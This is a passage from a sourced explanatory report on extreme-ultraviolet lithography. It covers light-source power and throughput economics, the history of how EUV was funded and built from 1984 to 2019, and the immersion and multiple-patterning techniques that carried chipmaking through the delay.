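A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 700 square centimetres, so a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre takes 14 joules. Fomenkov and colleagues estimate that exposing 100 wafers an hour requires about 0.55 watts at the wafer. At that power the exposure lasts about 26 seconds, which leaves 10 of the 36 seconds per wafer for moving and aligning it. They estimate that delivering 0.55 watts to the wafer requires a source of about 200 watts. The eleven reflections alone would reduce 200 watts to 4, and much of the remaining loss probably occurs because the mirrors together reflect only a very narrow band of wavelengths.

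With a 10-watt source, the same exposure takes more than eight minutes, and the machine finishes about seven wafers an hour. That is close to the actual rate in 2012, when Hans Meiling of ASML said, as Lammers reported, that the machines were running at 10 watts and six or seven wafers an hour. A DUV machine needs only a 90-watt source to expose 200 wafers an hour.

Suppose a machine costs €300 million and runs 80% of the time for five years. The purchase price alone adds about €1,200 to each exposure at seven wafers an hour, but less than €70 at 125 wafers an hour. Chipmakers compared the cost of EUV with that of DUV multiple patterning. Mark Phillips of Intel told a lithography conference that EUV had to replace at least three DUV masks, plus other processing steps, to be cost-effective, according to Semiconductor Engineering. An interview published by TRUMPF, the German company that makes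 the lasers, calls 125 wafers an hour the "magic number" for cost and links that rate to a stable 250 watts of EUV light.

Raising the light source's power helps less as exposures get shorter, because the time spent handling each wafer stays the same. Semiconductor Engineering quotes estimates that, for a resist that needs 30 millijoules, doubling the power from 125 to 250 watts raises throughput only from 70 to 90 wafers an hour. ASML therefore had to speed up the machine's moving parts as well as increase the source's power. It also had to reduce downtime, because the machines were available only 70% to 80% of the time around 2016 and the industry wanted at least 90%.

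### Source power and its missed dates

Reported figures for source power varied in 2012. Farrar and colleagues reported about 160 watts in short bursts with the source on 3% of the time, 50 watts on average without full control of the dose, and 20 watts that a chipmaker could use. *Moore's Law threatened by lithography woes* (Merritt, 2012), a report from a symposium that October, relayed the assessment that sources were nearly 20 times too weak. Experts there hoped for 200 watts by 2014 but warned that it could take longer.

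| Forecast | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial machines in 2006 (Bajt and colleagues) | 2001 | Chipmakers could start volume production in 2018 |
| 70 watts by mid-2013 (ASML, in Lammers) | 2012 | Just over 40 watts in mid-2014 |
| 200 watts by 2014 (Merritt) | 2012 | 210 watts for one hour in a laboratory by early 2016 |
| Ready for mass production by 2018 or 2019 (Semiconductor Engineering) | About 2016 | 250 watts and 125 wafers an hour in 2018 |

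Light sources at chipmakers' sites were less powerful than those in the laboratory. Around 2016, a laboratory source had already held 210 watts for an hour, while ASML was still upgrading its customers' sources from 80 to 125 watts. New Electronics' *Power source problem solved for EUV* reports that ASML demonstrated 250 watts in 2017 and reached 125 wafers an hour on its NXE:3400B machine. *Performance and availability of EUV Sources in high volume manufacturing* (Brandt, Graham and Fomenkov, 2021) reports that by 2021 customers had more than 85 machines, and the latest sources ran at 250 watts and were available 92% of the time.

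Much of the twentyfold rise in power, from 10 to about 200 watts, came from converting laser energy about six times as efficiently. The laser power reaching the droplets also rose about two and a half times. Most of the rest probably came from better control, because the first sources had to keep 45% of their power in reserve to hold the dose steady.

Power did not rise steadily. According to Wolff Zatezalo's *EUV light source engineers win Leibinger international award* (2021), ASML's team in San Diego got stuck at 80 watts and spent about a year going back to basics to find out which parts of the process worked and could be scaled up. The data led to a module that isolates the start of the laser from the amplifiers, which TRUMPF and ASML took from prototype to industrial product in nine months. Power reached 160 watts the night before one Christmas Eve and passed 200 soon afterwards. The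 most frustrating period was the next six months, when the team made adjustments to reach the final level.

Lammers quotes Nigel Farrar of Cymer as saying in 2012, when sources were still far too weak, "It is not physics; it is engineering." Farrar was right that no law of nature ruled out a stronger source, but his phrase makes the remaining work sound more routine than it was. The team later had to spend a year working out how its own source behaved. The forecasts of 2012 depended on solutions that nobody had yet made work at full power, and they were wrong. By about 2016 a laboratory source had run at more than 200 watts, and the forecast made then was right. Four forecasts are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the date depended on when engineers solved particular problems. They do not show how much sooner a larger team would have solved those problems.

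Source power rose from 10 watts in 2011 to 250 in 2018, doubling about every 18 months, but growth then slowed. Jacobs reports in *ASML pushes EUV power to 1,000 watts* that the best production machines in 2026 had 600-watt sources and exposed about 220 wafers an hour. If power had kept doubling every 18 months, it would have reached about 10,000 watts by then.

According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, the 1,000-watt result that made news in February 2026 came from a test in April 2025. Raising the droplet rate from 60,000 to 100,000 a second contributed most. In 2012, Farrar and colleagues found that conversion fell sharply at 80,000 because the plasma from one droplet disturbed the next. They suggested making the droplets travel faster to keep them further apart. The new source also hits each droplet with two shaping pulses before the main one.

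An ASML spokesperson told heise online that this was a research milestone, not a commercial one (*EUV Lithography*). Tom's Hardware expects machines with such a source, exposing 330 wafers an hour, in 2030 or later (*ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech*). They will need new resists, pellicles and projection optics, and a better way to remove debris. Michael Purvis, who leads ASML's work on the source, sees no fundamental obstacle to reaching even 2,000 watts, so a physical limit does not explain why progress slowed after 2018. It more likely slowed because 250 watts had made EUV worth buying and each further watt brought a smaller gain.

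Newcomers do not automatically start at ASML's current level. In October 2026, *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, in Tom's Hardware, reported a 15-watt prototype that was still years from being viable. Cymer's source produced 20 usable watts in 2012. The Chinese company can read what Cymer's engineers published, but it still has to develop a source that can run at hundreds of watts.

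## How EUV lithography was funded and built, 1984 to 2019

ASML brought EUV to market but started its own EUV programme only in 1997. By then researchers in Japan and the United States had been working on the idea for more than ten years, and American companies and government laboratories did much of the research behind the machines, as Potter points out in *How ASML Got EUV* (2025). Before the first products appeared in 2019, the work could have stopped at several points, when money ran out, a rival method looked better or a company gave up.

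### Three groups and their sceptics

In 1984, Hiroo Kinoshita of NTT, the Japanese telephone company, began to consider printing chips with soft X-rays, as people then called EUV light. He knew of nothing that could focus them well enough until he found a paper by Jim Underwood and Troy Barbee on the first layered mirrors for these wavelengths. He tested such mirrors, projected an image with them and presented it to the Japan Society of Applied Physics in 1986, according to *Hiroo Kinoshita*, an article from SPIE, the international optics society. Kinoshita later recalled that the audience seemed unwilling to believe he had made an image by bending X-rays.

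Like IBM, NTT was backing a rival method, X-ray proximity lithography, in which X-rays cast a shadow of the mask onto the wafer without needing to be focused. But Kinoshita's group had only about five other people, and NTT let them carry on. In 1989 he published a paper proposing suitable wavelengths, masks and resists.

In 1986, researchers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, asked the US government to support a similar idea. VerWey quotes the verdict as "extremely negative". The reviewers wrote that silicon chips would never need features as small as 100 nanometres, a size that memory makers passed in 2004. They had misjudged what chipmakers would want rather than what was physically possible. Bell Labs did not get the grant, but its scientists continued the research using light from a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator.

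The work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California grew out of research on laser-driven nuclear fusion. In Hofman's *Making EUV* (2022), a history published by ASML, the Livermore researcher Andrew Hawryluk remembers a visiting professor asking in December 1987 whether anyone could do anything useful with the team's results. Hawryluk spent the Christmas break writing a 30-page paper on EUV lithography. When he presented the idea at a conference, the audience was so hostile that he vowed never to mention it again.

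A week later William Brinkman of Bell Labs telephoned him. Brinkman later persuaded the US Department of Energy, which owns Livermore, to fund EUV research there and at Sandia National Laboratories. One argument for EUV was that it would fit into existing factories. Chip History's *Nat Ceglio*, a recollection of Hawryluk's boss, explains that each machine would have its own light source and still use masks and optics. It adds that X-ray lithography had no optics and that electron-beam writing was too slow.

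Sandia and Bell Labs then built the first system that used a laser to make the light. In 1991 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme on advanced lithography that ran for 14 years and cost about $1 billion, which covered rival methods as well as EUV.

### Intel's first bet

In 1992, Andy Grove, the head of Intel, approved $200 million for EUV research within the company, according to VerWey. Intel charged high prices because its chips were the most advanced, so it had more to lose than most if chips stopped shrinking.

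The physicist David Attwood, who led the EUV work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, gives another account in the SPIE article. Intel's research director, John Carruthers, had reviewed the options and concluded that the company had to bet on an industry-wide EUV project. Grove pounded the table in anger, but Gordon Moore could see no alternative, and Grove gave in. Attwood speaks of a billion-dollar bet and seems to place it after 1993, so he may be describing a later request than the one for $200 million. In both accounts, a few people at Intel made the decision, and the company's head needed persuading.

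Intel could have joined the X-ray effort instead. Potter reports that IBM alone had spent an estimated $1 billion or more on it by the 1990s, including about $25 million for its own synchrotron.

By 1993 the X-ray method had such a poor reputation that the people working on soft X-rays wanted a different name for their method. Rick Freeman, a manager at Bell Labs, suggested "extreme ultraviolet lithography" because it sounded like deep-ultraviolet lithography, which worked. The same year Kinoshita organised a meeting of about 50 Japanese and American researchers.

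### The government stops paying

The Department of Energy set up a national EUV programme in 1994, then cut its budgets and ended the funding around the start of 1996. Congress declined to replace the money. This threatened most of the people in the field, since about 225 of the roughly 300 researchers Kinoshita later credited with important contributions by 1996 worked in the United States.

Intel provided bridge money to keep the American teams together while it looked for partners. Dunn writes in *The EUV-LLC and the systems integration question* that the search took at least half a year. Potential partners had reason to hesitate. Solid State Technology's *Intel is prime mover to fund EUV litho project* (1997) reported that optical engineers did not agree EUV was achievable, "let alone economically viable".

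In September 1997 Intel announced EUV LLC, a consortium with two other American chipmakers, AMD and Motorola, that would spend $250 million over three years on work with Livermore, Sandia and Berkeley. In Intel's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Conference Call* (1997), the energy secretary, Federico Peña, said that $130 million would cover the laboratories' costs and the other $120 million would consist of materials, equipment and the companies' own staff. Sandia and Livermore would each get 45% of the laboratory money, or about $58 million, and Berkeley the remaining 10%. Many accounts instead describe the full $250 million as money for the laboratories.

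In return, the companies got exclusive rights to use the resulting inventions for EUV and first refusal on the machines that toolmakers would build with them.

Moore said on the call that nobody could tell in advance whether EUV or another method would win, and that he hoped the other programmes would continue until somebody could. Intel wanted a machine by 2002 for developing its processes.

Moore said the laboratories would have dropped the programme without the consortium. Solid State Technology's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997) also concluded that EUV would have disappeared as an option for lack of federal support. *EUV LLC* (Gwyn and Wurm, 2008) makes the stronger claim that chipmakers would never have had EUV as a manufacturing option, but Chuck Gwyn ran the consortium, so he was partly judging his own work. The narrower claim, that the American research would have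 stopped around 1997, is much better supported, because people said so at the time and Congress had already refused to pay. Researchers in Japan and Europe could have continued, but they made up only about a quarter of Kinoshita's list.

### Fourth place

SEMATECH, the American chipmakers' research consortium, convened a task force in 1997 to compare the possible successors to DUV. VerWey reports that it ranked EUV fourth, behind X-rays, electron projection and ion projection. But Diefendorff (2000) recalls in *Extreme Lithography* that the task force considered EUV the least likely of five candidates.

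Intel, AMD and Motorola had committed their own funds, so they carried on despite the ranking. If SEMATECH had controlled the money, the ranking could have ended the work. The laboratories announced the companies' prototype in May 2000. It was designed to print 70-nanometre features, using a 1,700-watt laser fired at a jet of xenon gas. Diefendorff considered the prototype the main reason EUV had moved from last place to first. Also in May, SEMATECH itself agreed to pay for better EUV optics from the German company Zeiss.

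The consortium's engineers also misjudged their options at first. SPIE reports that they began with six kinds of light source and met every six months to compare them. They initially ranked tin plasma, which ASML's machines use today, last.

Sandia finished assembling the prototype in 2001. "We have proven that EUV lithography works," Gwyn said in Sandia National Laboratories' *Partners Unveil First Extreme Ultraviolet Chip-making Machine*. The technology could print fine lines but could not yet make chips at a profit. The laboratories expected the prototype's design to expose about ten wafers an hour. They expected commercial machines to expose 80 an hour, cost $15 million each and be delivered in late 2005. ASML shipped its first preproduction machine in 2010, at a price of $120 million.

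### Choosing a toolmaker

EUV LLC did not plan to make machines for sale, so it needed a toolmaker to turn the research into a product. Nikon and Canon of Japan led the market, and ASML was also an established toolmaker. The American candidates were Silicon Valley Group (SVG), which supplied Intel, and the smaller Ultratech Stepper. Dunn wrote in 1997 that the three chipmakers did not care where a supplier was based as long as it delivered on time. Art Zafiropoulo, the president of Ultratech, warned that choosing a foreign company would begin to destroy the American lithography business.

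The US government cared about companies' nationality because taxpayers had funded the earlier research. Its agreement with EUV LLC required the participants to use the results to support American manufacturing. The government then barred the consortium from licensing the technology to Japanese toolmakers, whose dominance already worried Congress. Nikon had publicly supported the consortium in 1997, so a lack of interest doesn't simply explain its absence. Gwyn and Wurm later regretted that EUV LLC had not foreseen the ban, which they blame for the lack of strong competition among EUV toolmakers.

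Intel pushed for ASML to be included because it thought this would speed up the work, and the government agreed in February 1999 over objections from some officials. ASML promised to build an American factory comparable to its Dutch one, buy 55% of the components for its EUV machines from American suppliers, and share what it learned in Europe. It signed the contract that June, according to Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999).

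ASML already had a European programme with Zeiss and Oxford Instruments, set up in 1998 under Jos Benschop, the physicist it had hired to start its EUV work. TNO's *A partnership built on the dream of EUV success* (2023), from a Dutch research institute that worked with ASML, recalls that the company kept believing in EUV despite the sceptics. But ASML also hedged by forming a joint venture with the American equipment maker Applied Materials to develop electron projection, which ASML's *Joint development agreement announced to advance SCALPEL lithography* presented as a way to continue Moore's law. ASML dissolved the venture only in early 2001, on the grounds that EUV would expose wafers faster and serve more generations of chips.

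### The purchase of SVG

In October 2000 ASML, then the second-largest lithography company, offered to buy SVG, the fourth-largest. In the forum discussion *Dutch Align with US Export Controls on Some ASML Chip Tools*, usrnm (2025) quotes a 2001 news report that put the price at $1.6 billion in ASML stock. The US government reviewed the sale for about seven months and approved it on condition that ASML try to sell Tinsley, an SVG subsidiary whose lens-polishing skills mattered for defence.

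Intel wanted this sale too. SVG could have remained independent and become the American supplier of EUV machines, but Intel did not trust it to deliver one and lobbied for ASML to take it over. Dunn had raised a similar doubt in 1997, writing that SVG had not yet shown it could increase production. The purchase made ASML the largest lithography company in the world and brought it closer to Intel, which had long bought lithography machines from SVG. VerWey describes SVG as the last American supplier of these machines.

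ASML still had rivals in EUV after the sale. Nikon and Canon had joined a government-backed Japanese development association in 2002, and Intel helped Nikon keep competing. In 2003, after global chip sales had fallen by about a third in the dot-com crash, Intel bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to get Nikon to commit fully to EUV. Intel also invested $20 million in Cymer, a San Diego maker of light sources. The defence company Northrop Grumman had bought TRW, which had worked on the consortium's light source, and then closed that work down and gave its EUV patents to a university.

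### Predictions of failure

EUV LLC stopped work in 2004, and SEMATECH took over some of its tasks, including support for masks and resists. DUV remained useful for longer than expected, so chipmakers no longer needed EUV urgently. At a lithography conference in 2005, several researchers said EUV was heading for failure, and a keynote speaker predicted that nobody would ever use it to print wafers for profit. DARPA ended its lithography programme the same year.

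The sceptics had good evidence, since the light sources were too weak, nobody could make masks without defects, and every promised date had slipped. ASML had assigned a small team and modest resources to EUV in 2001. It could have put all its effort into DUV, which was selling well, but those sales also made it easier to keep paying for EUV. In 2006 it shipped two prototypes, one to imec in Belgium and one to a research centre in Albany, New York. The Albany team used its prototype to make the first full-size EUV test chips in 2008.

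In 2009, the lithography specialist Chris Mack bet his Lotus sports car that researchers would submit no EUV papers to the main lithography conference of 2011, according to IEEE Spectrum's *I believe in EUVL I do I do*. He was wrong, but others shared his doubts about EUV. In a poll at a conference session reported by ElectroIQ (2011), the audience named EUV as the new technology that chipmakers were most likely never to adopt. The same report said EUV was still clearly preferred to other new kinds of lithography.

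### Canon and Nikon give up

Canon and Nikon, the two Japanese companies, had first invested heavily in other methods. Canon worked on X-rays until about 2001, and Nikon gave up electron projection only in 2005, when it became clear that the method would be too slow. Both also kept working on EUV, and in 2007 Nikon said its first two EUV machines would go to Intel and Selete, a Japanese research venture. But Canon had given up on EUV by 2009, and Nikon did so in 2011.

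The main reason seems to have been money. *Focus: The ASML Way*, quoted by steve.blog (2026), says the Japanese engineers were no less capable than ASML's, but their companies were not prepared to keep spending so much on EUV. The American ban had denied them access to the consortium's research in its early years, and by 2003 the trade press already described Japan as trying to catch up. The ban may therefore have made their later decisions more likely, although the two companies still spent years developing EUV after it.

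When Canon left, Nikon and ASML remained. After Nikon left, ASML was the only company still developing a complete machine.

### What the chipmakers paid for in 2012

In 2012 ASML asked its biggest customers to help pay for new technology. VerWey reports that Intel committed $4 billion and that Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each. The chipmakers spent most of this money on shares. Under the terms announced that year, they paid about €3.85 billion for 23% of ASML and promised another €1.38 billion for research over five years.

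Intel paid about €2.5 billion for 15% of ASML's shares and €829 million for research. The passages on steve.blog give the price of the shares as €3.3 billion, but that figure includes the research money. TSMC took 5% of ASML, and Samsung, which joined last, took 3%.

ASML passed the money from the shares on to its other shareholders, so none of it paid for research. Much of Intel's research money was meant to develop machines for 450-millimetre wafers, which the industry later abandoned. EUV therefore received well under €1.38 billion of new research money from the deal.

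VerWey says ASML made the deal because it was short of cash, but that is hard to reconcile with ASML's decision to return €3.85 billion to shareholders. ASML probably also wanted its customers' commitment, since a chipmaker that owns part of ASML and has paid for its research has more reason to plan its factories around EUV. Without the deal, ASML could have paid for the research from its own profits, though it might have moved more slowly or shared less of the risk.

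### Buying Cymer and reaching the factory

The light source was by then the main obstacle. ASML had worked with possible suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States and had chosen Cymer, but Cymer's sources kept falling short of the promised power. Benschop says in Hofman's history that customers "practically crucified us" over the delays. ASML offered $2.5 billion for Cymer in late 2012 and completed the purchase in May 2013.

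Buying Cymer, which made the light source, let ASML put its own money and engineers into improving the source instead of waiting as a customer. ASML shipped its first production machine in 2013, but the source did not reach 250 watts until 2017. In 2018, chipmakers began spending billions on factories and the machines to go in them.

Samsung's Galaxy Note10 phones, released in 2019, were the first products with chips made using EUV, according to Hofman. Benschop, who had predicted volume production in 2006, showed his own Samsung phone at a workshop in 2019. He admitted to being 13 years late and reminded the audience that some of them had thought a product made with EUV would never exist. Intel, which had paid for EUV when almost nobody else would, had trouble with its manufacturing and didn't begin using EUV machines in production until 2023.

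### How much it all cost

Nobody has published a complete account of the spending. The larger known sums are very different in kind:

| Who paid | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, 1991–2005 | about $1 billion | Research on all advanced lithography, including rivals of EUV |
| Intel, from 1992 | $200 million | EUV research within Intel |
| EUV LLC, from 1997 | $250 million | The first three years of the consortium, about half of it in staff, materials and equipment |
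| Intel, 2003 | $110 million | Nikon bonds and an investment in Cymer |
| Intel, TSMC and Samsung, 2012 | €1.38 billion | Research at ASML, partly on larger wafers |
| Intel, TSMC and Samsung, 2012 | €3.85 billion | Shares in ASML |
| ASML, 2001 and 2013 | about $4.1 billion | The purchases of SVG and Cymer |

The shares and the two company purchases mostly transferred ownership, so counting them as research spending would greatly overstate the cost of the research. ASML spent the most on research, more than €6 billion over 17 years by its own account, though that figure probably includes some of its customers' money. Adding the American programmes brings the estimated research total to roughly $8 billion. This estimate excludes the partly government-funded Japanese and European programmes, the Department of Energy's early spending, and what suppliers such as Zeiss spent themselves.

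Private companies paid most of the total. Public money made up a much larger share in the early 1990s, when the sums were small and no company could yet expect a product. VerWey recommends that programmes of this kind receive $200 million to $300 million a year for five to ten years, or between $1 billion and $3 billion in total. By ASML's figure, even $3 billion would have covered less than half the cost of getting EUV into factories.

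### Who could have been replaced

Moore is the best candidate for a single person on whom EUV depended. If Attwood's story is accurate, Grove might have refused the money without Moore. No other company was offering to pay for an industry-wide EUV project. But the story is one physicist's recollection of a meeting inside another organisation, and Intel would still have had commercial reasons to act without Moore. Brinkman's telephone call may have kept Hawryluk in the field, but Bell Labs was already working on EUV and Hawryluk had colleagues at Livermore. Kinoshita was the first to show an image, and the Livermore group drew on his results. The proposal from Bell Labs in the same year suggests that the idea would have survived without him, perhaps with some delay.

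Production also came to depend on people with rare skills. According to steve.blog, only two people could wind and solder the tiny wires around the nozzle that shoots out the tin droplets, and their boss saw no way to automate the job. Losing them would have delayed deliveries while someone else learned the work, a smaller setback than losing the programme.

Intel was indispensable to the American work in 1996 and 1997. The government had stopped funding it, and AMD and Motorola joined only after Intel had kept the teams together and spent months recruiting partners. ASML became indispensable much later. In 1999 the consortium could have worked with Nikon or Canon if the government had allowed it, and three companies were developing EUV machines until 2009.

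In 2012 it mattered little which chipmakers paid for ASML's research, as long as enough of them did. Samsung's contribution was useful, but ASML had started the programme before Samsung agreed to join. It probably also mattered little that Cymer's $20 million in 2003 came from Intel, since any investor could have supplied it, although few had money to spare after the crash.

In several cases, when one organization quit or seemed unable to do the work, another was available. Cymer was already developing light sources when Northrop Grumman gave up TRW's work, and SEMATECH took over from EUV LLC. ASML could supply the machine that Intel did not trust SVG to build. When Canon left, ASML and Nikon remained. Nikon left in 2011, by which time an EUV machine cost $120 million and still exposed wafers too slowly to be worth buying. If ASML had also given up, no other toolmaker would have been ready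 to take over.

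## What happened to chips when new lithography came late

EUV reached factories about 14 years after the date by which the chip industry had expected to need a new kind of lithography. Transistors kept shrinking in the meantime because engineers found ways to print finer patterns with DUV, which suggests that Moore's law did not depend on EUV alone. In an earlier gap, around 1980, however, some chipmakers seem to have stopped making progress.

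### The stall of 1978 to 1982

In the 1970s most chipmakers used projection aligners, which copied a full-size mask onto the whole wafer in one pass. The market analyst G. Dan Hutcheson writes in Chip History's *Lithography tool and competitive transition history* that these machines reached their limit with the 64-kilobit memory chip, which Texas Instruments was first to introduce, in 1978. Chipmakers normally started production of a new memory chip when 20% to 30% of the chips worked, then raised that to about 50%. They couldn't do this with the 64-kilobit chip because the aligners were not good enough for features close to one micrometre. Hutcheson says Moore's law was on hold until 1982.

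The stepper, which exposes the wafer one small area at a time as today's machines do, solved the problem. A working 64-kilobit chip made with a stepper cost about a fifth as much as one made with an aligner, even though steppers cost about nine times as much for the same hourly output. A stepper cost $600,000 and exposed 11 wafers an hour, while an aligner cost $240,000 and exposed 40. But steppers left about one defect per square inch, compared with four for aligners, and they lined up the layers better.

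Few buyers calculated the cost per working chip, and they had two other options. One was an aligner with a shorter wavelength, for which hardly anyone had a suitable resist. The other was writing the pattern directly with an electron beam, but those machines cost $2.3 million and processed three wafers per hour of operation at best. Hutcheson blames much of the delay on the industry's failure to choose.

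This is one analyst's recollection, and his own firm had forecast that steppers would win. Other evidence suggests that the stall held back American memory makers more than the industry as a whole. Mollick found that Japanese firms brought out the 64-kilobit chip at about the date the industry expected, and Hutcheson agrees that Japan adopted steppers first. Burg and Ausubel fitted six waves of growth to the density of Intel's chips, and one is centred on 1980, so density was rising quickly in the middle of the supposed pause. Processors still had coarser features than memory chips, so they had room to catch up.

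### The missed date of 2005

According to VerWey, the industry's roadmap in the mid-1990s called for a new kind of lithography to be in volume production by 2005. Semiconductor Digest (1999) linked that date to the "100 nanometre" node. Microprocessor Report (2003) warned that Moore's law would soon be unsustainable without EUV, which Intel then planned to introduce in 2009.

Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of EUV* recounts that chipmakers first expected to need EUV at the "45 nanometre" node, then at "28 nanometre", then at "16/14 nanometre". They reached all three without it. In the years when they had expected to need EUV, Intel's transistor density rose about fifteenfold, from roughly 0.7 million per square millimetre to about 10 million. This was the last wave in Burg and Ausubel's data, centred on 2008.

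Lithographers joked about such forecasts. Chris Mack opened a 2004 talk with "Sturtevant's Law", which says that "the end of optical lithography is always six or seven years away" (*Optical lithographers look to immersion*, Laser Focus World, 2004).

### The plan for 157 nanometres

The industry's first plan for filling the gap, which failed, was to replace the 193-nanometre laser with a 157-nanometre fluorine laser. The shorter wavelength would have allowed features about 19% smaller with the same numerical aperture. The new machines needed lenses of calcium fluoride, a crystal that transmits 157-nanometre light.

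Calcium fluoride turned out to be birefringent, meaning it splits light into two parts that travel at slightly different speeds. This blurs the image. Engineers had seen the effect and blamed stress in the crystal, so they expected a stress-free crystal to eliminate it. But the physicists Burnett, Levine and Shirley explained that the effect is intrinsic to cubic crystals such as calcium fluoride.

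Lens makers could largely cancel the effect by combining pieces of crystal cut in different directions, but growing a good enough crystal took about three months, and the redesign delayed the programme by six to twelve months. Peter Silverman, who ran lithography equipment development at Intel, said in *Lens problems scupper 157nm* (2003) that the masks and their protective films would not be ready either. Intel needed development machines by the end of 2004 to start production in 2007, so it dropped the method in May 2003.

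Texas Instruments and IBM still supported 157-nanometre lithography. Schott Lithotec, which made lens material, insisted it could deliver by 2007, and it might have been right. But Silverman argued that each year of delay left fewer generations of chips over which to recover the investment.

### Water between the lens and the wafer

In 2002 Burn Lin, a lithography researcher at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, proposed that the industry instead keep its 193-nanometre lasers and fill the gap between the lens and the wafer with water.

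Water helps because of how numerical aperture depends on the material below the lens:

**NA = n × sin θ**

Here θ is the angle between the outermost rays and the vertical, and n is the refractive index, which measures how much a material slows light. Air has an index of about 1, so the numerical aperture can't exceed 1 in air. Lin (2006), in *Optical lithography*, considered a numerical aperture of 0.93 already difficult and expensive, and calculated that raising it to 0.99 would improve resolution by only 6%.

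The rays that carry the finest detail reach the bottom of the lens at a steep slant. If there is air below, the surface reflects them back into the glass. Water has a refractive index of 1.44, much closer to that of glass, so when it replaces the air, these rays pass through to the resist. At the same sin θ of 0.93, water raises the numerical aperture to 1.34.

Another way to describe the same gain is that the wavelength shrinks inside the water, from 193 nanometres to 193 / 1.44, or 134. That is shorter than the 157 nanometres the industry had been struggling to reach. With k1 at 0.3 and sin θ at 0.93, the smallest features would be:

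| Method | Wavelength below the lens (nm) | Smallest feature (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| 193 nm in air | 193 | 62 |
| 157 nm in air | 157 | 51 |
| 193 nm in water | 134 | 43 |

Water changes the wavelength of the light but not the energy of its photons, so chipmakers could keep their lasers, masks and most of their resist chemistry. Lin's *Immersion & EUV Lithography* lists the problems this avoided, including the supply of calcium fluoride, resists that absorbed too much 157-nanometre light, and the need to flush the machines with nitrogen.

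Researchers had proposed immersion lithography several times since the 1980s, but by the late 1990s they had almost forgotten it because EUV, electron beams and 157-nanometre light looked more promising, according to *Immersion lithography* (2008). Interest revived in 2001, when Switkes and Rothschild at MIT reported on immersion as a way to extend 157-nanometre lithography. Nikon backed the 193-nanometre version in the same year that Lin did, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *ArF immersion scanner*.

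After that the industry moved fast. Hofman (2023), in *How immersion lithography saved Moore's Law*, describes how the ASML researcher Jan Mulkens gathered a small team after a conference in December 2001. The team grew to about 20 people for the first full-size prototype, which produced images in autumn 2003. By February 2004 the laser maker Cymer had put its 157-nanometre products on hold. *193 nm Immersion Litho Continues to Pass Industry Scrutiny, Symposium Finds* (2004) reports that specialists at a symposium that August expected factories to start using immersion in 2007. ASML launched its first machine for volume production in 2006, with a numerical aperture of 1.2, and reached 1.35 a year later.

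Immersion lithography went from a revived idea to a production machine in about five years. EUV took more than thirty, largely because engineers also had to invent its light source, mirrors and masks.

Even so, the water caused many problems. Bubbles distorted the image, droplets left stains, and particles washed out from the edge of the wafer. At TSMC, Lin's team cut defects in one test from 170 to 70 by rinsing wafers after exposure. Exposing the fields in a different order lowered the average to about five per wafer in a typical batch, but reduced throughput by 15%. ASML consulted a fluid physicist at the University of Twente and built a ring around the lens to hold the water in place. Over several years, this let it move wafers three times as fast with about a tenth of the defects.

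### Printing one layer in several steps

With water between the lens and the wafer, chipmakers could print lines as narrow as about 40 nanometres in a single exposure. From about 2010 they needed finer lines, but EUV still wasn't ready, so they turned to multiple patterning.

The simplest version splits a crowded pattern between two masks:

1. Designers assign neighbouring features to different masks, so that the features on each mask are far enough apart to print.
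2. The factory prints the first half and etches it into the layer below.
3. It coats the wafer with fresh resist, prints the second half in the gaps and etches again.

Each exposure stays within the optical limit, but the two patterns are hard to align. If the second lands a few nanometres to one side, alternate gaps are too narrow. Some layouts also can't be split into two patterns. Three contact holes that are all too close to one another need three masks.

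A second version avoids the alignment problem for regular lines:

1. The factory prints lines at a pitch DUV can manage, say 80 nanometres.
2. It deposits a thin film over them, covering their tops and sides.
3. It etches the film off the flat surfaces, which leaves a thin wall on each side of every line.
4. It removes the original lines. Two walls now stand where there was one line, so the pitch is 40 nanometres.
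5. Treating the walls as the new lines and repeating the procedure brings the pitch to 20 nanometres.

The thickness of the film sets the width of the walls, so much of the work shifts from the companies that make lithography equipment to those that make deposition and etching equipment. imec's *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL* uses the four-fold version for metal wires. But the procedure makes only parallel lines, and cutting them into the pieces of a circuit takes further exposures.

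The extra steps needed without EUV are expensive. ASML calculated that a "7 nanometre" chip would need 34 lithography steps with DUV and 9 with EUV, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices*. Each EUV step would therefore replace almost four DUV steps on average, slightly better than the three masks that Mark Phillips of Intel said EUV had to replace to pay for itself. ASML made this estimate before anyone was mass-producing such chips, and it was selling EUV machines. In 2014 its technology chief, Martin van den Brink, had claimed that some layers would take as many as 13 passes without EUV. Intel's Mark Bohr disagreed that EUV was necessary and said "I cannot bet my career or Intel's future on it", according to eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML*.

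Bohr was right that it could be done. TSMC began high-volume production of "7 nanometre" chips with DUV in 2018, and a Chinese manufacturer later managed it too.

### Why the rival methods failed

Chipmakers would not have needed so many DUV steps if another new method had been ready. Several had strong backing, and three of them ranked above EUV in SEMATECH's comparison of 1997. VerWey describes what went wrong with most of them:

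- **X-ray proximity printing (IBM and NTT):** Without optics to shrink the image, the mask had to carry features as small as those on the chip, and its makers never solved the manufacturing problems. It also had to sit a few micrometres from the wafer, and below 100 nanometres the X-rays spread in even that small gap.
- **Electron projection (Bell Labs and Nikon):** The mask absorbed electrons, heated up and distorted, so layers did not line up. The limited current in the beam also kept throughput low.
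- **Ion projection:** Throughput was again too low, and reliable ion sources were large and expensive.
- **Nanoimprint:** This method presses a patterned stamp into the resist. Contact makes defects and alignment harder to control, which matters less in flash memory, because those chips can work around faulty cells. Its developers have therefore aimed mainly at flash.

Writing directly with an electron beam, the option from 1978, never became fast enough for mass production either. Hutcheson points out that the beam draws a pattern point by point, so it has more to draw each time the number of transistors doubles. Gains in writing speed went into keeping up with Moore's law.

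Most of these methods could print fine features, but they were too slow and expensive to compete with DUV machines, which kept getting faster. EUV had the same weaknesses for most of its history.

### What the delay cost

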